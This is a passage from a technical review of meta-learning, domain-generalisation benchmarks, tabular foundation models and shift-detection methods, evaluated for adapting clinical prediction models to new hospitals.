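| Breast masses on mammograms | 0.543 | 0.554 | 0.536 |
| Average of all 19 datasets | 0.745 | 0.708 | 0.678 |

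Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights had a higher average AUC than MAML on all 19 datasets, although the difference was within the margin of error on some of the hardest. Joint training on the medical tasks beat MAML on 17 datasets, tied on one, and did worse only on pneumonia.

These results are strong evidence against this version of MAML, but weaker evidence against meta-learning in general. Woerner and colleagues note that their training on the medical tasks may have been too simple to help. Because the tasks had different numbers of classes, they also had to modify MAML to start each new task with a final layer of zeros. This may have removed part of MAML's advantage, since on image benchmarks it loses accuracy when a random final layer replaces its learned one. Excluding related datasets also made the training tasks very different from the test task, and meta-learning tends to do worst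 under those conditions.

None of the three methods could make up for a lack of labels. On scans of the retina's layers, a network that started from ImageNet weights reached an AUC of 0.730 with five training images per class. The same network reached 0.992 with the full training set of more than 90,000 images.

### Prototypical networks and MAML on chest X-rays

*A Comparative Evaluation of Meta-Learning Models*, the chest X-ray study mentioned earlier, tested how well networks adapt to rare diseases. The networks learned from 29,903 X-rays showing 11 common conditions. In each test task, they had to distinguish between two of three rarer ones: pneumonia, hernia and oedema. Every method used a network with about seven million weights, pretrained on ImageNet.

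| Labelled images per disease | Prototypical network | MAML | First-order MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.2% | 60.4% | 60.7% |
| 7 | 67.2% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| 10 | 68.1% | 61.9% | 62.4% |

The figures are average recall, which is the share of each disease's images that the network identified correctly, averaged across diseases. With two equally common classes, this equals balanced accuracy. The prototypical network does not change its weights for a new task, which reduces the risk of overfitting to five or ten images.

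MAML may have had too little training to reach its best performance. Its training used 1,000 tasks, whereas studies on image benchmarks often use tens of thousands. Longer training would have been slow, because 1,000 tasks already took 44 minutes, compared with less than one minute for the prototypical network.

In a breakdown by disease, MAML is ahead on pneumonia and hernia, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the overall results. Over many random pairs of diseases, the three recalls should average about 62% for MAML and 68% for the prototypical network, but the published values average 37% and 36%. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence that MAML is better for particular diseases.

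All the images came from one dataset, so the test involved new diseases but no new hospital. It also didn't compare the meta-learning methods with ordinary fine-tuning, so the result is useful for choosing between those methods but does not show whether any of them was better than fine-tuning.

### Prompts learned across users

Meta-learning can also change the written instructions given to a model (its prompt) instead of its weights. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried this with the large language model Qwen3-30B-A3B in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*. They treated each user as a task and sought one prompt that would help the model learn any new user's preferences from that user's past choices.

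The procedure started from a handwritten prompt, which the language model used to turn a user's history into a short profile. The model then used the profile to predict the same user's further choices, and rewrote the prompt based on its mistakes on some of the 40 training users. Byrne and colleagues kept the version of the prompt that did best on 30 validation users and applied it to 200 new users.

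The two tasks were predicting which of 15 categories a user would assign to a news article and predicting how many stars out of five a user would give a product.

| Method | Accuracy on news categories | Average error in stars |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.645 | 0.500 |
| Profile of a random other user | 0.665 | 0.565 |
| Handwritten prompt | 0.775 | 0.400 |
| Meta-learned prompt | 0.765 | 0.425 |
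| Meta-learned prompt, trained with mismatched histories | 0.740 | 0.425 |
| 20 past examples from the user, without a profile | 0.790 | 0.250 |

The meta-learned prompt was no better than the handwritten one it started from. It also did not significantly beat a prompt trained on mismatched data, in which each training user's profile came from another user's history. For star ratings, showing the model 20 of the user's own past ratings worked much better than any profile. A short summary probably loses details such as how generously a user usually rates.

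More training users did not help either. Accuracy on news categories was 0.740 with 10 training users, 0.775 with 20 and 0.755 with 40. With 200 test users, each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Across nine versions of the experiment, accuracy averaged 0.094 lower on the test users than on the validation users. Byrne and colleagues attribute this gap to overfitting, because they selected each prompt for its performance on the 30 validation users. Part of the gap may instead be because the validation users were easier to predict, since they all had at least 16 past choices and their questions came from those histories.

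Byrne and colleagues also argue that the procedure could never have worked, because its training score hardly depended on whether a profile belonged to the right user. They base this on validation accuracies of 0.833 with the right histories and 0.800 with the wrong ones, a difference of two answers out of 60 (95% interval −0.050 to 0.117). The main test suggests that the right history does matter, since a random user's profile gave an accuracy of only 0.665. There is good evidence that the procedure failed to improve on the handwritten prompt, but not that it failed for this reason.

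This experiment is only indirect evidence about MAML and Reptile, because they change weights. Its comparisons with the original prompt and with mismatched training data would be just as useful in a hospital study. For example, if a meta-learned model does equally well when each support set comes from the wrong hospital, it has not learned to adapt to hospitals.

### When data from other groups make predictions worse

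Negative transfer occurs when a model does worse than it would have done without the data from other groups or tasks. The earlier formula for how far to adapt shows when to expect it. It moves the weight a fraction f = τ²/(τ² + v) of the way from the training hospitals' central value to the estimate from the new hospital's labels, where τ² is the variance between hospitals and v is the error variance of the estimate. If the new hospital's true best weight lies a distance D from the central value, the average squared error is

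$$f^2 v + (1-f)^2 D^2$$

Using the new hospital's labels alone gives an average squared error of v. Transfer is therefore harmful when

$$D^2 > 2\tau^2 + v$$

With v = 25 and τ² = 100, transfer helps a hospital up to 15 units from the centre and harms any hospital further away. If the training hospitals are nearly identical, with τ² = 1, the limit falls to 5.2 units. For a hospital 30 units away, the average squared error is 25 without transfer, 52 with transfer when τ² = 100, and 832 with transfer when τ² = 1.

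More labels reduce v, so the compromise depends less on the other hospitals, which limits the damage. Another remedy is to give each new task a more suitable central value. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski, 2026) does this by comparing the causes behind different tasks. For example, type 1 and type 2 diabetes have overlapping symptoms but different mechanisms, so a model that relied on symptoms alone might transfer too much from one to the other.

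Their method describes the causal mechanism of each task t by a short list of numbers, z. Before seeing any labels from the task, it assumes that the task's weights φ follow a normal distribution:

$$\phi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta + W z_t,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

Ordinary Bayesian meta-learning uses the same centre θ for every task. Here, the learned matrix W shifts the centre according to each task's causal description, so tasks with similar mechanisms start from similar weights.

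For the training tasks, Mäkinen and colleagues calculate z from estimates of cause and effect. A new task may have no data for such estimates, so they ask an expert to judge how similar its causes are to those of the training tasks. The method infers z from these judgments, allowing for errors in them. It then adapts the weights to any labelled examples available for the new task.

Suppose θ = 0, W = 10, σ² = 100 and v = 25, and the best weight for a new disease is 22. Starting from the common centre of 0 gives an average squared error of 35.4, worse than the 25 from using the new labels alone. If the expert's judgments give z = 2, the centre moves to 20 and the error falls to 16.2. But if they wrongly give z = −1, the centre moves to −10 and the error rises to 57.

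Mäkinen and colleagues report that their method produced less negative transfer and adapted better than other methods, both in simulations and when transferring predictions between diseases in a large clinical dataset. The method assumes that tasks with similar causes also have similar relations between inputs and outcome. This is more plausible for related diseases than for hospitals. Two hospitals may treat the same disease, with the same biological causes, and still need different models because their monitors give different readings or their doctors order tests for different reasons.

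### What separates the favourable and unfavourable results

The number of labels only partly explains when meta-learning does better. In the seismic study, its lead over joint training shrank as the number of labels increased, much as it did between 50 and 300 patients in the lung cancer study. But in MedIMeta, MAML lost even with only five labelled images per class.

Network size may account for some of the difference. In the seismic study, meta-learning did best in networks with a few hundred or a few thousand weights. The largest network in that study had 274,017 weights, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million. Only the seismic study varied network size while keeping everything else the same, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues to networks as large as ResNet-18.

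The tasks in MedIMeta also had less in common. Every seismic task was to detect an earthquake in noise, whereas a MedIMeta network might train on mammograms and images of blood cells before being trained to recognise retinal diseases. Hospitals that predict the same outcome from the same measurements are closer to the seismic case, but a study rarely includes 141 hospitals.

The measured benefit of meta-learning may depend most on the strength of the method it is compared with. Myren and colleagues compared it with joint training on the same simulated recordings, but not with a network pretrained on a larger outside collection. Woerner and colleagues included a network pretrained on ImageNet, which beat both joint training and MAML on average. If their medical training also began from ImageNet weights, it made those weights worse; if it began from random weights, ImageNet was the better source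 of features. A gain over joint training on a small dataset therefore does not show that meta-learning would beat fine-tuning from the best pretrained model available.

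## Benchmarks of transfer without labels from the new group

A hospital that has just adopted a model may not know any of its patients' outcomes, so it cannot fine-tune the model. Some training methods are meant to work there without any of the hospital's data, and others adapt the model to its unlabelled records. Researchers have tested both kinds, mostly on images and on tables with thousands of rows.

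### Worst-group training and invariance

Joint training minimises the average loss, so it can accept a high loss in one group in exchange for lower losses elsewhere. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest loss among the training groups:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here L_g is the loss in group g. In the earlier example from Dwork and colleagues, joint training chose a classifier that was no better than guessing in half the groups. Group DRO would choose the classifier with an error of 0.3 in every group.

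Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), whose need for many varied groups came up earlier, splits the model into a part Φ that computes features and a classifier w that uses them:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_g L_g(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } L_g(\,\cdot\circ\Phi) \text{ for every } g$$

MLDG, the meta-learning method that simulates held-out groups during training, also needs no data from the new group.

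Group DRO has two weaknesses with small datasets. One hospital may have the highest loss only because its measurements are noisy, and training then concentrates on patients whom no model could predict well. A flexible network may also fit every training patient almost perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in all the groups, so improving the worst group makes little difference.

Improving accuracy on the worst training group is also different from preparing for a new group. Zhang and colleagues found that group DRO raised accuracy at the worst angle from 74.3% to 79.3% on rotated handwritten digits, where all the angles had occurred in training. But it lowered accuracy on characters written by 35 new people, from 62.9% to 58.1% for the worst writer and from 80.1% to 74.4% on average.

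### DomainBed

In 2021 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a benchmark that tested every method with the same network and the same amount of tuning. They found that carefully tuned joint training had a higher average accuracy than the best specialised methods of the time. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists this result among several findings that joint training is hard to beat.

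The table gives their results on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, as compiled in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026). Each column is labelled with the style left out of training.

| Method | Photographs | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 97.2% | 84.7% | 80.8% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
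| MLDG | 97.4% | 85.5% | 80.1% | 76.6% | 84.9% |
| Group DRO | 96.7% | 83.5% | 79.1% | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| IRM | 96.7% | 84.8% | 76.4% | 76.1% | 83.5% |
| CORAL | 97.5% | 88.3% | 80.0% | 78.8% | 86.2% |

CORAL, which makes the averages and correlations of the features similar across groups, was the only one of these methods to beat joint training on average, by 0.7 points. With only four held-out styles, such small differences are weak evidence of which method is best.

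In its original test on PACS, MLDG beat joint training by 2.8 points on average and by 5.9 points on sketches. In DomainBed, it trailed joint training by 0.6 points on average and by 2.7 points on sketches. The accuracy of joint training rose from 67.2% to 85.5% between the two tests, probably because of a stronger pretrained network. The stronger network therefore improved accuracy far more than any of the specialised methods did.

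Joint training has also improved since then. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a 2025 study in which ERM++, a version of joint training with further tuning, outperformed all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed.

### Newer benchmarks with images, sound and video

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained results more favourable to specialised methods in their benchmark, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* They compared joint training with eight methods for data that combine several kinds of recording, such as video and sound, and trained 7,402 networks for 95 transfer tasks. For each method they tried the default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose among them using only data from the training groups. The held-out outcomes could not influence this choice, whereas in the fitness studies they did.

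| Task | Joint training | Best specialised method | Trained on the test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen activities, new kitchen | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals or cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, new operating condition | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment, new dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

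The first two rows are for video with sound. The gain over joint training on motor faults was a substantial 8.3 points, although Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. Three of the eight methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) had a higher average accuracy than joint training in all ten combinations of dataset and recording type. The others were riskier choices. MBCD, for example, was the best method for the kitchen videos but the worst for the motors, where it was slightly less accurate than joint training.

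MOOSA's advantage may not carry over to clinical tables. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of recording from another, and a table of blood tests and ages doesn't contain separate kinds of recording.

The number of groups can also change which method looks best. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) created 12 image datasets, each with 400 groups made by redrawing pictures of 20 subjects in 20 styles. They compared methods by accuracy in the worst groups. Balancing, which gives small groups more weight in training, remained competitive, but the ranking of the methods changed as the number of groups grew. The benchmark tested fairness between groups rather than transfer to a new hospital, so it supports balancing mainly as a simple baseline.

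### Benchmarks with tables

*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) compared joint training with nine other methods, including group DRO and IRM, on three tables of 546,543 to 4.4 million rows. One test was to predict the power used by a cargo ship in later periods and unfamiliar winds. Joint training's average error rose from 996 kilowatts in familiar conditions to 1,576 in unfamiliar ones. Group DRO had an error of 1,784 and IRM 1,782, but results varied so much between runs that joint training was not clearly better. In weather forecasting, all ten methods had errors between 1.73 and 1.77 °C in unfamiliar climates.

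Classification benchmarks show similar results. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) summarises TableShift, which compared 19 types of model on 15 tasks. No method designed for distribution shift consistently beat gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data. Some methods slightly reduced the performance gap between familiar and new groups, but they also did worse on the familiar ones, so the smaller gap does not show that they transferred better.

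These benchmarks used large datasets, and small ones may favour different models. Helli and colleagues tested models on ten small real-world tables, using earlier periods for training and later ones for testing. In the later periods, the average AUC was about 0.72 for a jointly trained neural network, 0.80 for CatBoost (a decision-tree method) and 0.82 for TabPFN (a tabular foundation model). They attribute the neural network's poor result to the lack of training data. The type of model therefore made a larger difference than most of the specialised training methods above.

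### Adapting to unlabelled data

If the new hospital can supply patient records without outcomes, a model can use them to adjust its predictions. Zhang and colleagues proposed adaptive risk minimisation (ARM), which trains a model to make good use of such records. A round of training has four steps:

1. Pick a training group at random and draw a batch of labelled examples, such as 50, from that group alone.
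2. Adapt the model using the inputs in the batch but not their labels.
3. Calculate the adapted model's loss on the same batch, now using the labels.
4. Change both the starting weights and the adaptation procedure so that this loss would have been lower.

At a new hospital, only step 2 remains. If θ stands for the starting weights and h for the adaptation procedure, with its own weights φ, the objective is

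$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_g\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(f(x_k;\theta'),\,y_k\big)\right], \qquad \theta' = h(\theta, x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi)$$

Unlike MAML, ARM can use the same batch to adapt the model and to calculate the loss, since the adaptation step never uses labels.

Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptation procedures. The first recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalise its internal features. The second computes a short list of numbers from each example, averages the lists over the batch and gives the result to the model as an extra input, called the context. The third takes a gradient step on a learned loss that needs no labels.

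The choice of procedure matters in the earlier two-feature example. A context network could learn to detect the sign of s from the correlation between x₁ and x₂. Normalising the two inputs separately would give no information about s if half the patients die in every group, because the average and spread of each feature are then the same for both signs.

The table shows average accuracy for groups absent from training. The corruptions are changes to photographs, such as blur or noise.

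| Method | New writers | New corruptions, CIFAR-10-C | New corruptions, Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 80.1% | 69.8% | 41.4% |
| Normalisation on the test batch, no ARM | 81.1% | 79.4% | 42.8% |
| Normalisation with ARM | 85.7% | 80.9% | 44.9% |
| Context network, batches from mixed groups | 81.5% | 68.2% | 42.3% |
| Context network with ARM | 85.7% | 79.2% | 43.3% |

Zhang and colleagues report gains of 1 to 4 points over earlier methods. The source of the improvement over joint training varied by benchmark. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary normalisation on the test batch provided 9.6 of the 11.1 points, and meta-learning provided the other 1.5. For new writers, meta-learning provided 4.6 of the 5.6 points.

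The context network with mixed batches is a useful control because it had the same architecture and training images as the ARM version. It did worse in all three tests, by up to 11 points. Training on one group at a time therefore helped, which is good evidence that the ARM version learned to adapt to groups.

When test images arrived one at a time, the models adapted to nearly their full accuracy after about 10 rotated digits or 25 photographs from Tiny ImageNet-C. A small hospital could easily supply 25 unlabelled records. The number of training groups is a larger obstacle, because the models tested on photographs had 56 kinds of corruption to learn from.

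The benefit also depends on the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that ARM helped on one of the DomainBed problems, but they chose their own tests because adaptation seemed likely to help there. In most DomainBed problems, the same relation between image and label is meant to hold in every group, so adapting to each group is less likely to help.

### How a tabular foundation model learns from a table

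A tabular foundation model uses a different kind of meta-learning, in which a labelled table replaces the gradient steps of MAML. TabPFN, one of the best known, learns from artificial tables:

1. Generate a table from a random causal model, in which some variables determine others, and choose one variable as the outcome.
2. Divide the rows into a support set and a query set.
3. Give the network the support rows with their outcomes and the query rows without them, and have it predict the missing outcomes.
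4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its error on the query rows, and repeat with millions of other tables.

Researchers give the pretrained network their own labelled patients as the support set and new patients as the query set. The network predicts the new patients' labels in a single pass, without changing its weights. Pretraining has, in effect, taught it a general procedure for learning from small tables.

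*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) describes the final step in the third version of TabPFN. The network gives each labelled row a weight for its relevance to the new patient. The predicted probability of death is the total weight of the patients who died. If three rows have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the patients in the first and last rows died, the prediction is 0.7.

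This design suits a dataset of a few hundred patients, but it does not prepare the model for a new hospital. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that the support and query rows of each artificial table come from the same process. So although the pretraining tasks vary greatly, none contains a shift between the labelled patients and the new ones.

### Nine tabular models on TableShift

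In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (July 2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine tabular foundation models on three of the TableShift datasets. They compared the AUC on new rows from the training groups with the AUC in a held-out group. The difference is the shift loss described in earlier sections.

| Dataset | Outcome | Held-out group | Training rows | Test rows, training groups | Test rows, held-out group |
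|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Whether a person votes | Southern US states | 37,548 | 4,694 | 23,103 |
| Childhood Lead | High lead level in a child's blood | Different level of household poverty | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 |
| HELOC | Whether a borrower repays a credit line | Different repayment rate | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 |

The reported falls in AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. Models with a higher AUC on the training groups generally had a higher AUC on the held-out group too. HELOC was a partial exception, because two versions of TabICL did best on the held-out group despite only moderate results on the training groups.

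Several of the paper's other conclusions are unreliable because its statements conflict:

- It reports the largest losses for Childhood Lead, but also concludes that a change in outcome rates, the shift assigned to HELOC, matters most.
- It states that every model lost AUC on every dataset, but also that some models improved slightly in the held-out group.
- It classes TabPFN and TabFM as pretrained on real data, although its own description of TabFM mentions only artificial tables. Kim and colleagues also describe TabPFN as pretrained on artificial data. The comparison of real with artificial pretraining therefore has little meaning.

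The falls in AUC on HELOC are also imprecise. With 278 test rows from the training groups, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.03 if the two outcomes are equally common, and more if they are not. A fall of 0.06 is only about twice that standard error. Repeating the test with five random seeds, as Loza and colleagues did, does not remove this uncertainty. Differences between models are more precise because all the models were tested on the same rows.

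A change in outcome rates alone should not lower the AUC, which compares positives with negatives regardless of how many there are of each. Any real fall in AUC on HELOC must therefore come from some other difference between the groups.

The test included no decision-tree models, so it cannot show whether tabular foundation models transfer better than the usual alternatives. The smallest training set, HELOC, had several times as many rows as the clinical datasets discussed earlier, and the other two were far larger.

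### Training tabular models for shifts

Helli and colleagues tried to fill the gap in pretraining with Drift-Resilient TabPFN. In their artificial tables, each row belongs to a time period, and some causal relations change between periods. A second random causal model controls these changes, so several relations can shift together. The network has to predict outcomes in later periods from labelled rows in earlier ones, which exposes it to changes in the relation between inputs and outcome.

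On eight artificial test datasets, this raised the AUC in later periods from 0.749 for the strongest baseline to 0.844. On ten real datasets, the AUC was 0.822, against 0.820 for ordinary TabPFN. The predicted probabilities improved more clearly, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy falling from 0.083 to 0.062. Helli and colleagues note that the shifts in their artificial tests were larger, and real changes may also be less regular than those in the artificial tables.

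In a later, less favourable test, Nguyen and colleagues applied the model to 14 datasets with various shifts, and accuracy on the shifted data fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. On the datasets where the shift was harmful, it fell by 2.2 points. Most of these shifts were between places, populations or image styles rather than periods, which is outside the model's intended use. Training for gradual change over time does not seem to help a model cope with a new hospital.

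Kim and colleagues instead combined a tabular foundation model with group DRO. In their simulation, 90% of the training rows came from two large groups and 10% from two small ones, while all four groups were equally common in the test data. TabPFN's accuracy was about 66% on average but only 31% in the worst group. For a typical test row from a small group, just 23% of the attention weight went to labelled rows from the same group.

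They retrained only the part of the network that adjusts these weights (8,320 numbers, or 0.016% of the model) to reduce the loss in the worst group, and the 23% rose to 56%. The method finds groups by clustering similar rows, so it needs no group labels. It also raised average worst-group accuracy across five real benchmarks. It assumes that the test data contain the same kinds of patient as the training data, in different proportions. It could therefore help a hospital with many patients of a type that was rare in training, but not one whose patients differ from all those in the table.

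### Detecting a harmful shift

When a model cannot adapt reliably, it would help to know when to distrust it. Nguyen and colleagues developed a warning method for tabular foundation models, CALD, that requires no outcomes from the new group:

1. Set aside some labelled patients from the training hospitals as a reference set, and take a batch of unlabelled patients from the new hospital.
2. Record the model's predictions for the new batch.
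3. Fine-tune the last part of the network for 50 steps with two aims, to predict the reference patients correctly and to contradict the recorded predictions.
4. Record the final loss on the reference patients. Raise an alarm if it is lower than in all but the lowest 5% of trial runs with batches from the training hospitals.

If the new patients resemble the reference patients, contradicting the predictions for one set damages the predictions for the other, and the reference loss stays high. If the new patients are very different, the network can contradict one set of predictions without damaging the other, and the loss falls, so a low loss is a warning sign that the groups differ.

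Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 simpler signals on 14 datasets, using batches of 128 examples. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which happened in seven datasets. They set each method to raise false alarms on about 5% of batches from the training distribution. The table averages their results over the seven harmful and seven benign shifts.

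| Method | Harmful shifts detected | Benign shifts without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Highest predicted probability | 95% | 45% |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 86% | 14% |
| GradOrth, based on the network's features | 76% | 64% |

CALD with TabICL had the best balance between detecting harmful shifts and avoiding needless alarms, but it was only slightly better than the simplest signal, which checks whether the model's highest predicted probabilities have become unusually low. That signal detected just as many harmful shifts and raised somewhat more needless alarms.

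The heart disease dataset is the closest to the clinical problems in earlier sections, with 13 measurements on patients from one American and one Hungarian hospital. Accuracy was 15.6 points lower at the Hungarian hospital. CALD detected the drop in 71% of batches. Several simpler comparisons of the two sets of inputs detected it every time, but they also raised alarms for most of the benign shifts. CALD also raised needless alarms. With TabPFN, it did so for 92% of batches when the training data came from emergency admissions and the test data from planned ones, even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

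In theory, CALD's false-alarm rate is at most about 7% with 50 trial runs and settings fixed in advance. This guarantee does not cover the results above, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the fine-tuning step size partly using data they knew was shifted. They report similar average detection with a fixed step size.

CALD uses only the new patients' inputs, so it cannot detect a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome if the inputs look the same. An alarm also doesn't show how to correct the model, so the hospital would still need to collect outcomes.

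### A shared model with a correction for each group

Some organisations have data on many small groups, with a few outcomes from each. *CTRL Your Shift* (Jain, Bansak and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler approach for them, called clustered transfer residual learning. One of its examples is predicting which asylum seekers will find work within two years in each of Switzerland's 26 cantons.

The method first trains one shared model on all the data. It then calculates the residuals, the differences between actual outcomes and the shared model's predictions, and trains a second model to predict them:

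$$\hat f(x, g) = \hat f_{\text{shared}}(x, g) + \hat r_{C(g)}(x)$$

Here C(g) is a cluster of groups that includes group g. If the shared model predicts a 30% chance that somebody will find work, and the correction for the canton is 8 points, the final prediction is 38%.

A correction trained on one small canton would be unreliable, so the method also uses data from cantons with similar residuals. To find them, it trains a separate correction model for each canton on 80% of the data. It then searches for the combination of cantons whose correction models best predict the target canton's residuals in the other 20%. It repeats this many times with different splits, then adds the most frequently chosen cantons one at a time and keeps the smallest cluster that performs about as well as the best. If no other canton helps, the cluster contains only the target.

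Jain and colleagues give a formula for when adding another group's data should help. In a simplified model, using only the n patients of the target group gives an error proportional to 1/n. Adding m patients from another group changes this to

$$\kappa\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n+m}$$

where κ measures how strongly the two groups differ. With 500 patients from another hospital, a hospital with 50 patients benefits if κ is below 0.022. A hospital with 500 patients of its own benefits only if κ is below 0.004. Small groups can therefore gain from data that would cause negative transfer in larger ones.

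The gains were clearest on simulated data from 50 locations, some of which followed similar rules. Each location had 40 to 2,000 people. The figures below are the average squared errors of random forests in the smallest third of locations.

| Method | Simulated data | Swiss asylum data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each location | 0.212 | 0.102 |
| One shared model | 0.228 | 0.095 |
| Shared model with separate corrections | 0.199 | 0.094 |
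| Shared model with clustered corrections | 0.182 | 0.094 |

On the Swiss data, clustering made no difference to this error, and the corrections barely improved on the shared model. The method is also meant to help match people to cantons. When the model used clustered corrections, 40.1% of the people assigned to a canton for which it ranked them in the top 20% found work, compared with 39.4% for the shared model. Each percentage has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so this small advantage is uncertain.

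For a new group without known outcomes, only the shared model is available, because the method needs outcomes to calculate residuals and choose a cluster. Jain and colleagues' shared model also uses the location as an input, so researchers would have to retrain it without that input or treat the new location as one of the old ones. Twenty labelled patients would hardly be enough to choose a cluster, since an 80/20 split leaves only four for comparing the candidates. A hospital with so few outcomes would probably do better to start with the recalibration described earlier, which estimates a single number.
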